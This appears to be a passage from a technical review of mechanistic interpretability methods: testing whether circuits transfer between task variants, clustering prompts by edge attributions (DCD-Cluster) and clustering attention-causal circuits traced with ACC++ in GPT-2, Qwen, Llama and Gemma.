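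### Transfer between variants of one task

Researchers are more likely to mix mechanisms by accident within one task than across different tasks, so Rai and colleagues built 32 variants of their four tasks. Seventeen are for entity binding, seven for IOI, five for arithmetic and three for sequence completion. The IOI variants include prompts with a third person, an extra filler sentence, or labels such as "Person X" in place of names. The entity-binding variants include lists of two to eight items, and a family of eight variants (P1 to P8) in which the list always has eight items and the question is about the first item in P1, the second in P2, and so on. The arithmetic variants add a third number or put the sum into words. The sequence-completion variants differ in how many earlier names the model needs to match.

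The researchers compared variants along one dimension at a time, such as list length or queried position. For each pair of variants i and j, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant, then measured Δ(i→j), the shortfall when i's circuit replaces j's own on j's test prompts.

A small shortfall might only reflect which 200 prompts happened to be in the test set. The researchers therefore estimated a noise floor for each variant by bootstrapping, which means resampling the data at random:

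1. Draw two new test sets from the variant's 200 test prompts, with replacement, so that some prompts appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Measure the faithfulness of the variant's own circuit on both sets and take the absolute difference.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times. The noise floor is the 95th percentile of the differences.

A transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than both variants' noise floors. The floors ranged from 0.013 to 0.219, with a median of 0.056.

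For example, on Qwen's P8 prompts, the P8 circuit scored 0.93 and the P1 circuit only 0.27. The shortfall of 0.66 is far above the noise floor, so transfer from P1 to P8 fails. In the other direction, the P8 circuit scored 1.22 on P1 prompts, higher than the P1 circuit's own 0.80, so transfer succeeds. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the P1 circuit's score on P1, but its full table of results shows that this is the P8 circuit's score on P8.)

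The 136 pairs had these outcomes:

| Task | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Transfer neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Circuits for sequence completion always transferred when the prompts changed.

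### What one-way transfer can mean

The most common outcome is the hardest to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may contain the other or that the two may overlap, but several other explanations require only one mechanism.

One possible explanation is that the search found a poor circuit. Qwen's circuit for three-item lists scored only 0.41 on its own test prompts, while the circuits for the other list lengths all scored at least 0.82 on those same prompts. The three-item circuit also fell short by at least 0.26 on every other length. All six pairs that include it therefore count as one-way transfer, and this one weak circuit is enough to explain them.

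Even a very small shortfall can count as a failure, because it only has to exceed the noise. Every arithmetic circuit scored at least 0.90 on every variant it was tested on. The two one-way pairs in arithmetic come from shortfalls of about 0.03, which are weak evidence for any difference in how Llama adds.

Finally, one variant may need more of the same mechanism than another. In the copying experiments of Bayat Makou and colleagues, circuits found on rarer tokens were larger and transferred better. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they were right on 92.1% of prompts with more common tokens, while circuits found on more common tokens were right on 71.7% of prompts with rarer ones. Further tests nevertheless suggested a single copying mechanism. The circuits in the variant experiment all keep 5% of the edges, so size cannot directly explain why they transfer in only one direction, but 5%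 may be more than enough for one variant and barely enough for another.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also shortened their copying prompts by removing ten tokens between the pattern and its repetition. In the 160-million-parameter model, the circuit found on the long prompts was right on 88.9% of the short prompts, compared with 82.7% for the circuit found on the short prompts. On the long prompts, the long-prompt circuit was right 92.4% of the time and the short-prompt circuit 80.4%. This would probably count as one-way transfer under a test like that of Rai and colleagues, but Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that the model uses the same copying mechanism for both lengths.

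### The seven pairs that fail both ways

These are the pairs that Rai and colleagues found to fail in both directions, with shortfalls and noise floors in hundredths of faithfulness:

| Model and task | Variants (i, j) | Shortfall i→j | Shortfall j→i | Noise floor | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | names, letter labels | 27.0 | 12.7 | 4.0 | 0.30 |
| Llama, IOI | names, letter labels | 14.2 | 10.1 | 3.2 | 0.38 |
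| Qwen, IOI | names, letter labels | 7.8 | 26.9 | 5.8 | 0.39 |
| Llama, IOI | three people, filler sentence | 6.4 | 24.2 | 4.7 | 0.47 |
| Llama, entity binding | P1, P8 | 39.0 | 18.1 | 12.2 | 0.45 |
| Qwen, entity binding | P3, P8 | 53.8 | 12.1 | 5.8 | 0.46 |
| Qwen, entity binding | P4, P8 | 30.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 0.48 |

Changing names to letter labels gives the most consistent result, because transfer fails in both directions in all three models. But this changes the structure of the prompt as well as its vocabulary. The word "Person" comes before every label, including the missing one, so the model could attend to what followed "Person" earlier, which it can't do with ordinary names. That could be a real difference in mechanism, but it would be between two kinds of prompt structure.

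Some of the other failures are less convincing. In three of the seven pairs, the smaller shortfall exceeds the noise floor by 0.02 or less. On P3 prompts in Qwen, the P8 circuit scored 0.96 and the P3 circuit scored 1.08. The P8 circuit came closer to the full model's score of 1, but the transfer counts as a failure because the P3 circuit overshot that score.

The noise floor is also too low, because it covers variation in the test prompts but not in the circuit, which could change if the search used another sample of prompts. The paper's results suggest that this omission matters. Both experiments include a Llama circuit for ordinary two-name IOI prompts, found with the same method from the same number of prompts. The circuit in the mixing experiment scored 1.06 and the one in the variant experiment scored 0.90, a gap of 0.16, which is more than three times the largest noise floor for IOI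 on Llama (0.047).

Repeating the search on fresh samples of each variant would measure how much the circuits vary from sample to sample. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this three times for each group of tokens, and circuits from different repeats performed almost equally well on each other's test prompts, with accuracy ratios of 0.990 to 1.017. They used different models and a different search method, so their result does not establish how stable the variant circuits are.

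### How much the edges overlap

Two reference values help interpret the circuits' Jaccard similarity. Rai and colleagues found circuits on two separate halves of the same variant's prompts, and the similarity between those circuits was 0.580. Two random sets that each contain 5% of the model's edges have a similarity of about 0.026, because on average they share 0.25% of the edges and together cover 9.75%.

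Pairs that transferred both ways had a median similarity of 0.54, and one-way pairs had a median of 0.55. Both are only slightly below the figure for two halves of one variant, so the overlap is not evidence that one-way pairs use different mechanisms. Pairs that failed both ways, which have the strongest evidence of different mechanisms, had a median of 0.45. Two circuits of equal size with that similarity still share 62% of their edges, compared with 73% for the two halves.

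The split-half figure is a rough guide because overlap depends on the task and model. For instance, Llama's circuits for entity-binding lists of different lengths had similarities of up to 0.84, above the supposed ceiling of 0.58. A separate split-half figure for each variant would be a fairer comparison. Even an unusually low similarity would not prove that two mechanisms exist, since Chen and colleagues found nearly disjoint circuits for the same prompts.

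### Accuracy and unstable scores

Differences in accuracy make the variants harder to compare. GPT-2 small was right on 99.8% of the letter-label IOI prompts but only 60.8% of those with three people. Rai and colleagues point out that when a model does badly on a variant, a transferred circuit may score lower because the variant is difficult rather than because the mechanism has changed.

Low accuracy can also make faithfulness unstable. The formula divides by the difference between the full model and the empty circuit, which can be close to zero if the model can barely do the task. When the two boxes had colours instead of letters, Qwen got 57% of prompts right, and guessing between the two items would give 50%. The letter-box circuit had a faithfulness of 2.49 on these prompts, with a noise floor of about 1.22. The researchers had to drop this pair, which would have been the 137th.

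Less extreme cases remain in the data. Of the 817 faithfulness values the paper reports for variants, 125 are below 0 or above 1, with a minimum of −0.85 and a maximum of 2.49. Such values are legitimate, but a shortfall between two of them is hard to interpret as a lost share of the model's behaviour.

The results also depend on the scoring method. Every EAP-IG circuit scored above 0.3 on its own variant, with a median of 0.90. With plain EAP, 17 of 59 circuits scored below 0.3, including four that scored zero or less. If a circuit does not work on the prompts it came from, its failure on other prompts is not evidence about mechanisms. The 136 outcomes all come from EAP-IG, which avoids the worst of this problem.

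### Models with known mechanisms

In a pretrained model, researchers know which variant each prompt belongs to but not which mechanism the model uses for it. To test a method properly, they need a model whose mechanisms they have established some other way.

The closest example is a set of small transformers that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained on two rules, with a cue that selects between copying and recalling a memorised list. Seven of the ten models learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers switched off all the attention heads in three of the four layers, and then separately all the MLP blocks in those layers. In one model, switching off the heads cut accuracy on copying from 1.00 to 0.00 and left the memorised rule at 1.00. Switching off the MLP blocks cut accuracy on the memorised rule to 0.20 and left copying at 0.99. Six models showed this kind of separation,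 and the researchers excluded the seventh because its memorised rule also relied on attention.

They then searched for circuits three times per rule in each of the six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had a similarity of 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. Their accuracy on the other rule's prompts was 0.577, compared with 0.5 for guessing between the two rules' answers.

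This contrast is much sharper than that between variants in pretrained models, where similarity fell only from 0.58 to a median of 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. The networks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the variants look more like partly shared mechanisms than separate routes. The two-rule models are also an easy case, because each rule depends on a different type of component and the researchers excluded the model in which the routes overlapped. The researchers gave the search labels for which prompts followed which rule, so the experiment does not show that a method could find the groups without them.

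Other test models have known circuits but no known groups of prompts. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) released 86 small transformers, 85 of which implement short programs. The tool Tracr compiles each program into a transformer, but the result has unrealistic weights, most of them zero, so the researchers train a second network to match the compiled one's behavior. During training, they swap internal states between inputs. Swaps in the components assigned to the program must have the same effect as in the compiled transformer, and swaps elsewhere must leave the output unchanged.

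Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these networks and a model trained on a simplified IOI circuit to compare circuit-finding methods. Plain EAP performed poorly, while EAP-IG was competitive with ACDC, a slower method that tests edges one at a time and removes those whose removal barely changes the output. This is a reason to give the EAP-IG results in the mixing experiment more weight than the two exceptions under plain EAP. But each network performs one task with one circuit, so its prompts don't divide into groups that a method could recover.

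*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes how to build transformers that do the same task with different known programs, but each program is in a separate network. Pîslar and colleagues assigned different algorithms to different inputs within one network, but they inferred the groups after training and had no known correct grouping to check them against. A stricter test would put two known programs into one network and let an ordinary property of the prompt, such as its length, determine which one runs. Researchers could then hide the labels and test whether a method recovers both the groups and their circuits.

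## Clustering prompts by their edge attributions

Rai and colleagues also tried to recover the groups in their mixed prompts without using the labels. Their approach, data-driven circuit discovery (DCD), first groups prompts that the model seems to process similarly and then finds one circuit for each group. The DCD-Cluster version forms the groups by clustering attribution scores. The labels give each prompt's task and variant, not its mechanism, so a cluster that matches a variant is only a candidate for a group that the model processes by a distinct mechanism.

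### The procedure

DCD-Cluster has six steps:

1. Score every edge on every prompt with EAP-IG, without averaging. Each prompt then has its own list of scores, with about a million entries for Llama.
2. Binarise each list. Rank the prompt's edges by absolute score, keep the smallest set of top edges that holds 99% of the total, and write 1 for those edges and 0 for the rest.
3. Reduce each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the prompts differ most and gives each prompt's position along them.
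4. Choose the number of groups, K, with the gap statistic, a measure of how much tighter the clusters are than clusters in structureless data.
5. Group the prompts with k-means. The algorithm starts with K centres, assigns every prompt to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its prompts, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
6. Find a circuit for each group in the usual way, averaging scores over that group's prompts only.

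Binarising keeps a few edges with very large scores from dominating the comparison, but it also discards the sign of each score. In the earlier example of cancellation, edge P helped on ABBA prompts and hurt on BABA prompts. All four prompts would have the same binary list, so no clustering could separate them. Rai and colleagues report similar results without binarising, so losing the signs may not matter much for their prompts. A binary list also omits which signal passes along each edge. Franco and colleagues, who cluster circuits traced from single prompts, record this information and found it crucial for good clusters.

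The choice of 20 dimensions seems fairly safe, because the silhouette score was stable in pilot runs with 5 to 50 dimensions. This score measures how much closer prompts are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. The description of the distance measure is less clear. The paper lists Jaccard distance (one minus Jaccard similarity) as the metric for every clustering algorithm, but standard k-means uses straight-line distances between coordinates, and after PCA the coordinates no longer describe sets of edges.

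### A worked example

Here are invented scores for six prompts in a model with five edges:

| Prompt | A | B | C | D | E | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.02 | 1.0 | A, B, E |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.02 | 0 | 1.0 | A, B, E |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 | A, B, C, E |
| 4 | 0 | 0.02 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 | C, D, E |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | C, D, E |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.02 | C, D |

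The scores for prompt 1 add up to 4.02, and 99% of that is 3.98. The scores for edges A, B and E add up to 4.00, so the binary list keeps them and drops D. For prompt 3, the same three edges add up to only 4.0 out of 4.4, so the list also keeps C.

Prompts 1 and 3 share three edges out of the four that either one uses, which gives a Jaccard distance of 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. Prompts 1 and 4 share only E, out of five edges, so their distance is 0.80. These are all the distances:

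| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

Distances within {1, 2, 3} and within {4, 5, 6} are at most 0.33, and distances between the two groups are at least 0.60. K-means finds the same groups when run directly on the binary lists with K = 2, starting from prompts 3 and 4. The squared distance between two binary lists is the number of edges on which they differ. Prompt 1 differs from prompt 3 on one edge and from prompt 4 on four, so it joins prompt 3. Prompt 6 joins prompt 4 for the same reason. Moving the centres to the group means does not change any prompt's group, so the algorithm stops.

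Now suppose a circuit may contain three edges. These are the mean scores, with the three largest in each row forming the circuit:

| Prompts averaged | A | B | C | D | E | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.84 | A, C, E |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 1.00 | A, B, E |
| 4, 5, 6 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.80 | 1.10 | 0.67 | C, D, E |

The averaged circuit takes the strongest edge from each group and leaves out B and D. It accounts for 76% of the total score on the first group and 69% on the second, while the group circuits account for 96% and nearly 100%. The real loss would be larger if the other edges depended on B and D. If all five edges were allowed, the single circuit would cover both groups and, as in the mixing experiment, its faithfulness would not show that there were two.

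### Choosing the number of groups

K-means needs the number of clusters, K, in advance. The natural measure of fit is the within-cluster dispersion W_K, the sum of squared distances from each prompt to the centre of its cluster. W_K can't be used on its own to choose K because it falls as K rises. In the example it is 6.67 for one group, 1.33 for two and 0.67 for three, and it reaches zero at four because there are only four distinct lists.

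The gap statistic, which Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, introduced, compares the drop in W_K with the drop in data that have no clusters:

Gap(K) = (log W*_{K,1} + … + log W*_{K,B}) / B − log W_K

Each W*_{K,b} is the dispersion of one of B reference sets, clustered in the same way. Rai and colleagues draw 20 such sets, with points spread evenly over the smallest box that contains the real data in the 20 PCA dimensions. A large gap means the real clusters are tighter than those in the reference sets.

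The rule is to pick the smallest K for which

Gap(K) ≥ Gap(K+1) − s_{K+1}, where s_K = sd_K · √(1 + 1/B)

and sd_K is the standard deviation of log W* across the reference sets. If Gap(2) were 0.60, Gap(3) 0.63 and s₃ 0.05, the rule would choose two groups, because a third adds less than the simulation error. *Semiparametric Elliptical Mixture Clustering for High-Dimensional Data* (2026) prefers this rule to taking the largest gap because in many dimensions the gap can keep rising as the clustering adds small artificial clusters.

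The original rule can choose K = 1, which means there is no reason to split the data. Rai and colleagues try only K = 2 to 20, so DCD-Cluster always returns at least two groups, even when the model handles every prompt in the same way. They also use only 20 reference sets. According to R Documentation's *Gap Statistic for Estimating the Number of Clusters*, 500 are enough to keep the gap curve almost the same from one run to the next.

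A more basic problem is that the rule compares the prompts with evenly spread points, while prompts built from templates are never evenly spread. A repeated verb or sentence frame can produce a tight clump of attribution lists without any change of mechanism. This may be why the rule worked badly on mixtures of variants that differ along one dimension. It returned a median of 10 groups for mixtures of two or three variants. In all their within-task experiments, Rai and colleagues therefore set K by hand to the number of variants. The clustering still doesn't use information about which prompt belongs to which variant, but someone studying an unfamiliar set of prompts would not know the right K.

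*A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function* (Mohajer, Englmeier and Schmid, 2011) reports earlier findings that the gap statistic tends to overestimate the number of clusters. In the paper's own simulations with 100 dimensions and two clusters, the gap rose with every added cluster, so the rule had no stopping point. The rule can also miss small groups. With two round clusters whose centres were five standard deviations apart, it found both only if the larger had less than about six times as many points as the smaller. It could therefore overlook a mechanism that the model uses on one prompt in ten.

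The number of groups also depends on the clustering algorithm. Rai and colleagues tried k-means with PCA, k-means with truncated singular value decomposition (SVD, a similar way to reduce dimensions), an algorithm that merges prompts step by step, and one that splits them step by step. On the mixtures of several tasks, the rule chose these numbers:

| Model | Variants in the mixture | K-means, PCA | K-means, SVD | Merging, SVD | Splitting, SVD |
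|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| Qwen | 8 | 7 | 8 | 13 | 12 |
| Llama | 13 | 11 | 11 | 9 | 11 |

On a mixture of ten entity-binding variants in Llama, all four versions produced two groups. Two may be too few, or it may be correct, since different variants can share a mechanism. But the same rule for choosing the number of groups, K, gave 10 for sets with two or three variants, so the chosen K is not a reliable count of mechanisms.

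### Recovering the tasks

In the main test, Rai and colleagues mixed variants of different tasks in one set of about 1,000 prompts per model. They used 60% of the prompts to form clusters and find circuits, and kept the rest for validation and testing. GPT-2's mixture had two tasks, Qwen's had three and Llama's had all four. They chose the number of clusters, K, with the gap statistic.

Every cluster in all three models contained prompts from only one task. GPT-2 had seven clusters, four for IOI and three for sequence completion. Qwen also had seven, and Llama had eleven. Many clusters contained only one variant of the task. On GPT-2, IOI prompts with two names, with three names and with letter labels fell into separate clusters. On Llama, the three kinds of addition prompt also fell into separate clusters.

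On GPT-2, each cluster's circuit had high faithfulness on prompts from its own task and close to zero on the other task. In a random-partition control, the researchers split the prompts at random into the same number of groups, with the same sizes, and found a circuit for each. Those circuits were about equally faithful on all the prompts.

The method succeeded without seeing any labels, but the test is easy because anyone could tell a list of boxes from an addition problem by the words alone. The result shows that attribution lists from single prompts are not too noisy to cluster. It gives little evidence about whether clustering can find two mechanisms among prompts that look alike.

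Mixing very different tasks may hide smaller differences. In Llama's mixture, the entity-binding prompts about the first and last of eight items (P1 and P8) share a cluster in the paper's breakdown, though another passage describes them as separate. P1 and P8 are one of the seven pairs whose circuits fail to transfer in either direction. When the researchers clustered only prompts that differed in queried position, P1 and P8 fell into separate clusters. One possible reason is that PCA, with 20 dimensions, captures the largest differences, which in a mixed set are those between tasks.

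### Recovering the variants of one task

The within-task experiments are a harder test, and the results vary. The table compares how DCD-Cluster placed some variants with the largest faithfulness shortfall when Rai and colleagues exchanged the variants' own circuits:

| Model | Variants | Placement by clustering | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI, names and letter labels | exact split | 0.27 |
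| GPT-2 small | IOI, ABBA and BABA | mostly separate | 0.33 |
| Llama | IOI, ABBA and BABA | same cluster | 0.14 |
| Llama | sums of two and three numbers | exact split | 0.00 |
| Llama | sequence completion, shortest match and longer ones | almost exact split | 0.00 |
| Qwen | entity binding, commas and full stops between items | no separation | 0.57 |

Splits go with large shortfalls in the first two rows, as expected if clusters reflect mechanisms, but not in every task. Llama's addition prompts split perfectly into sums of two numbers and sums of three, although the circuits for the two groups are interchangeable. Both circuits score 0.93 on sums of two numbers and 0.90 on sums of three. In sequence completion, 199 of the 200 prompts with the shortest match formed their own cluster, yet their circuit did as well on prompts with longer matches as the circuits found on those prompts.

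Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialization, meaning that circuits look specialised for different inputs but do the same computation. They found it first in copying and then, in a smaller experiment, in subject–verb agreement, where circuits for common and rare words had different edges but transferred broadly in all five Pythia models. If two kinds of prompt consistently lead the search to different edges, clustering will separate them whether or not the difference matters. A clean split is therefore a reason to run a transfer test, which is still needed to check whether the mechanisms differ.

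In the last row, by contrast, clustering did not separate the comma prompts from the full-stop prompts, even though one circuit fell far short. Each cluster contained equal numbers of both, so k-means must have split the set by something else. The shortfall may be misleading, because the circuit for full stops scored only 0.45 on its own prompts. The row does show that not every change in wording produces a cluster.

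The clusters are most interesting for queried position in entity binding, because there is independent evidence about the mechanisms. With K set to eight, one for each position, Qwen had a cluster of 54 prompts, all from the first position (P1), and a cluster of 58, with 56 from the last (P8). Llama similarly had a cluster of 74 prompts, all from P1, and a cluster of 82, with 67 from P8 and 15 from P7. In both models, prompts from the middle positions were spread over the remaining clusters.

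This partly fits the finding of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who also studied these two models, that the positional mechanism dominates at the ends of a list and weakens towards the middle. Such a gradual change would explain why the middle positions have no clear boundaries and why the P8 cluster includes some of P7. But it does not explain why P1 and P8 differ from each other, since both should rely mainly on position. They may use the same mechanism with different edges for "first" and "last". Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used longer lists, with 20 clauses instead of eight, so the balance between mechanisms may differ.

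### The pairs that fail to transfer

Clustering is most likely to help with the seven pairs of variants whose circuits fail in both directions. DCD-Cluster separated 100% of the examples by variant in the four IOI pairs and 87% to 99% in the three entity-binding pairs, compared with 50% for a random split. So where there is some evidence of different mechanisms, clustering recovers the boundary between variants, provided that someone supplies the right K.

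Rai and colleagues next checked whether different circuits found on these clusters did better on different variants of the test prompts. This pattern was clear in four of the seven pairs and weaker in a fifth. With the random-partition control, it appeared in two of the seven.

Four against two is a small difference. If all 14 outcomes were independent, chance would produce a lead at least that large about 30% of the time. They are not independent, because three of the pairs involve letter labels and another three involve P8. The near-perfect separation is much stronger evidence than the faithfulness patterns, but only about which edges have high scores. The addition prompts in Llama separated just as well, even though their circuits did not differ in what they could do.

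For the remaining pairs, where at least one circuit transfers, the clusters' circuits did not consistently beat those from random groups. This could be because most of these variants share a mechanism or because the clustering failed to find real differences. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Scoring each prompt by its best circuit

A set of K circuits is hard to compare with a single circuit, because something has to decide which circuit to use on each test prompt. Rai and colleagues used best-of-K faithfulness, which takes the highest score that any circuit reaches on a prompt x:

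f*(x) = max over k of f(C_k, {x})

They then average f* over the test prompts. On GPT-2's mixture of tasks, an early version of their paper reported a best-of-K faithfulness of 86% for DCD with 5% of the edges, compared with 64% for a single EAP-IG circuit.

Taking the maximum favours any set of circuits, however they were found. Suppose two circuits score 0.9 and 0.5 on one prompt, and 0.5 and 0.9 on another. Each circuit averages 0.7, but taking the better score on each prompt gives an average of 0.9. Adding a circuit can never lower the score. The maximum can also select circuits that overshoot the full model, since faithfulness can exceed 1.

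The random-partition control measures how much of the gain comes from this choice. The early version gave the average shortfall below a faithfulness of 1 across all circuit sizes, where lower is better:

| Circuits | GPT-2 small | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for the whole mixture | 0.130 | 0.065 | 0.022 |
| One per random group | 0.041 | 0.027 | 0.007 |
| One per cluster (k-means, PCA) | 0.039 | 0.020 | 0.007 |
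| One typical prompt's circuit per cluster | 0.093 | 0.067 | 0.012 |

Random groups achieved about 98% of the improvement on GPT-2, 84% on Qwen and all of it on Llama. They also scored slightly higher than the clusters in all three models on a second measure, average faithfulness with credit for overshooting. So the increase from 64% to 86% is not evidence that clustering found mechanisms. Rai and colleagues now treat best-of-K faithfulness only as a check that the circuits together cover the test prompts, and rely instead on the content of the clusters and the pattern of scores across prompts.

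The last row uses the same clusters but replaces each cluster's circuit with the one from its most central prompt. This does much worse than averaging within the cluster, and on Qwen it does no better than using one circuit for all prompts. Averaging helps even when the prompts are fairly similar, probably because scores from a single prompt are very noisy.

### Assigning new prompts

Best-of-K scoring also can't predict which mechanism the model will use on a prompt the model has not yet processed, because it chooses a circuit only after measuring how well every circuit reproduces the model's answer. Rai and colleagues leave for future work how to assign new prompts and how to handle clusters that have no description a person can recognise.

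One simple way to assign a new prompt to a group would be to score it with EAP-IG, apply the same binarisation and PCA, and choose the nearest k-means centre. This would at least avoid choosing the circuit by its result. However, EAP-IG needs a known answer and a suitable counterfactual prompt, so the method would work only for prompts that have both. It would also assign every prompt to an existing group, even if the model handled it in a new way.

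## Clustering circuits traced from single prompts: word order and language

Franco and colleagues' method, ACC++, traces a separate circuit for each prompt from one ordinary run of the model, without counterfactual prompts. The edges of each circuit show which components caused each attention head to attend where it did. When the researchers clustered the circuits for IOI prompts, GPT-2 small's circuits formed one cluster for ABBA prompts and one for BABA prompts, but the circuits from two other models did not split this way.

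### How ACC++ traces a circuit

ACC stands for attention-causal communication. A head at one token (the destination, d) computes a score for each token it can attend to (a source, s):

score(d, s) = x_dᵀ Ω x_s

Here x_d and x_s are the residual streams at the two tokens, and Ω is the head's query-key matrix, which is fixed after training. Softmax turns the scores for all the sources into attention weights that add up to 1, so raising one source's score lowers the other sources' weights.

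Singular value decomposition splits Ω into a sum of simple parts:

Ω = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ_R u_R v_Rᵀ

Each part pairs a direction u_k at the destination with a direction v_k at the source, and σ_k is the strength of the pairing. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pairs. To find out why a head attended from d to s, ACC++ takes these steps:

1. Split the residual stream at d into the outputs of earlier components.
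2. Take the part of each output that lies along each direction u_k. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal, and the candidates' contributions add up exactly to the score.
3. Estimate each candidate's effect on the attention weight with integrated gradients, averaging the gradient while all the scores grow from zero to their real values.
4. Remove candidates, starting with the largest estimated effect, and recompute the attention weight each time. Stop when it falls below a threshold τ. The removed candidates become edges of the circuit.
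5. Do the same on the source side with the directions v_k, removing each candidate from all the sources at once.

The researchers start from the components that directly affect the logit of the right answer. They apply these steps to every head among them, then to the heads those edges come from, and repeat until no heads remain. Tracing one prompt took 5 to 10 seconds on CPUs for GPT-2 small and about a minute on a GPU for Gemma-2 2B.

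Here is an invented example with five source tokens and a threshold of 0.5. The head attends to "Mary", and three candidates contribute to its scores:

| Candidate | Added to Mary's score | Added to each other token's score | Estimated effect on attention to Mary |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.4 | 0 | 0.31 |
| b | 1.2 | 0 | 0.26 |
| c | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

The attention weight on Mary is 0.77. Candidate c adds the most to Mary's score but has no effect on attention, because it raises every other score by the same amount. Removing candidate a lowers the weight to 0.45, which is below the threshold, so the search stops and the circuit contains only candidate a.

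The example also shows that differences between ACC++ circuits can exaggerate differences in how the model works. If b contributed 1.4 and a contributed 1.2 on another prompt, the circuit for that prompt would contain only b. The two circuits would share no edge at this head, even though both signals act on both prompts.

The circuits also depend on the threshold τ. Franco and colleagues set τ = k/d, where d is now the number of tokens the head can attend to, so a head must give a token k times an even share of its attention to reach the threshold. They chose k by plotting the attention weights, whose distribution bends at values of k between 1.5 and 2.5. They used 2.5 for the English IOI prompts and 1.5 for the multilingual ones. A lower k gives larger circuits, and they leave a principled rule for choosing k to future work.

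### What the edges mean

Treating each singular direction as a separate channel is an assumption. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, tested it in a toy model whose features they could observe directly. They trained a head to attend whenever one feature was present at the destination and another at the source. The head's strongest pair of singular directions lined up with those two features. They also proved that the match is exact for a single pair of features if features are spread evenly in all directions. In GPT-2 and Pythia, where the true features are unknown, they could only confirm the indirect prediction that a few directions account for much of a head's attention score.

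The approach began with Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, who used it to trace communication between GPT-2's heads on IOI. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, then developed ACC, the direct predecessor of ACC++. ACC chose components and directions separately. It also replaced softmax with a simpler measure, which Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, describe as a head's preference for one token over the average of the others. Pairing each component with a direction and using the real softmax makes the circuits much smaller. These are the average numbers for IOI:

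| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

The smaller circuits still account for the attention weights in the sense that removing their signals pushes each weight below the threshold, which is a different standard from faithfulness. Franco and colleagues separately tested the effect on answers and found that removing or strengthening the signals changed IOI performance more than doing the same to random signals, even though the residual stream barely changed.

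ACC++ also leaves out two parts of the computation. Its edges explain why a head attends to a token, but not how the model produced the content that the head copies. And if a signal comes from an MLP block, the trace stops there and doesn't show which inputs made the block produce it. For example, Gemma-2 2B completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the trace, MLP 17 writes a signal at "is" that makes a later head attend to "Dallas", but the trace doesn't show why MLP 17 wrote it. If the model processed two groups of prompts differently only inside its MLP blocks, the groups could have identical ACC++ circuits.

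### Comparing and grouping the circuits

Franco and colleagues turn each circuit into a set and measure the Jaccard distance between sets. They tried three kinds of set, which record increasing detail:

- Nodes: the heads and MLP blocks in the circuit (156 possible members in GPT-2 small).
- Edges: the connections from components to heads (10,296 possible members).
- Pairs of edge and singular vector: each connection together with the direction it uses (658,944 possible members).

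If head J sends a signal to head H along direction 3 on one prompt and along direction 7 on another, the first two kinds of set are the same for both prompts, but the sets of pairs don't overlap. None of the sets records token positions, so two circuits don't count as different just because the names are in different places.

The researchers then use average-linkage clustering. Every prompt starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their members. In the earlier six-prompt example, the identical prompts 1 and 2 merge first, as do 4 and 5. Prompt 3 joins the first pair at a distance of 0.25, and prompt 6 joins the second at 0.33. The two groups merge only at 0.80, the mean of the nine distances between them.

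The method produces a tree of merges called a dendrogram. Unlike k-means, it doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, but someone still has to choose the height at which to cut the tree. In the example, any cut between 0.33 and 0.80 gives two clusters.

The researchers represent each cluster by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others in it. The model used this circuit on a real prompt, so they can read it step by step, but it may include details specific to that prompt.

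### Name order in GPT-2, wording in Pythia

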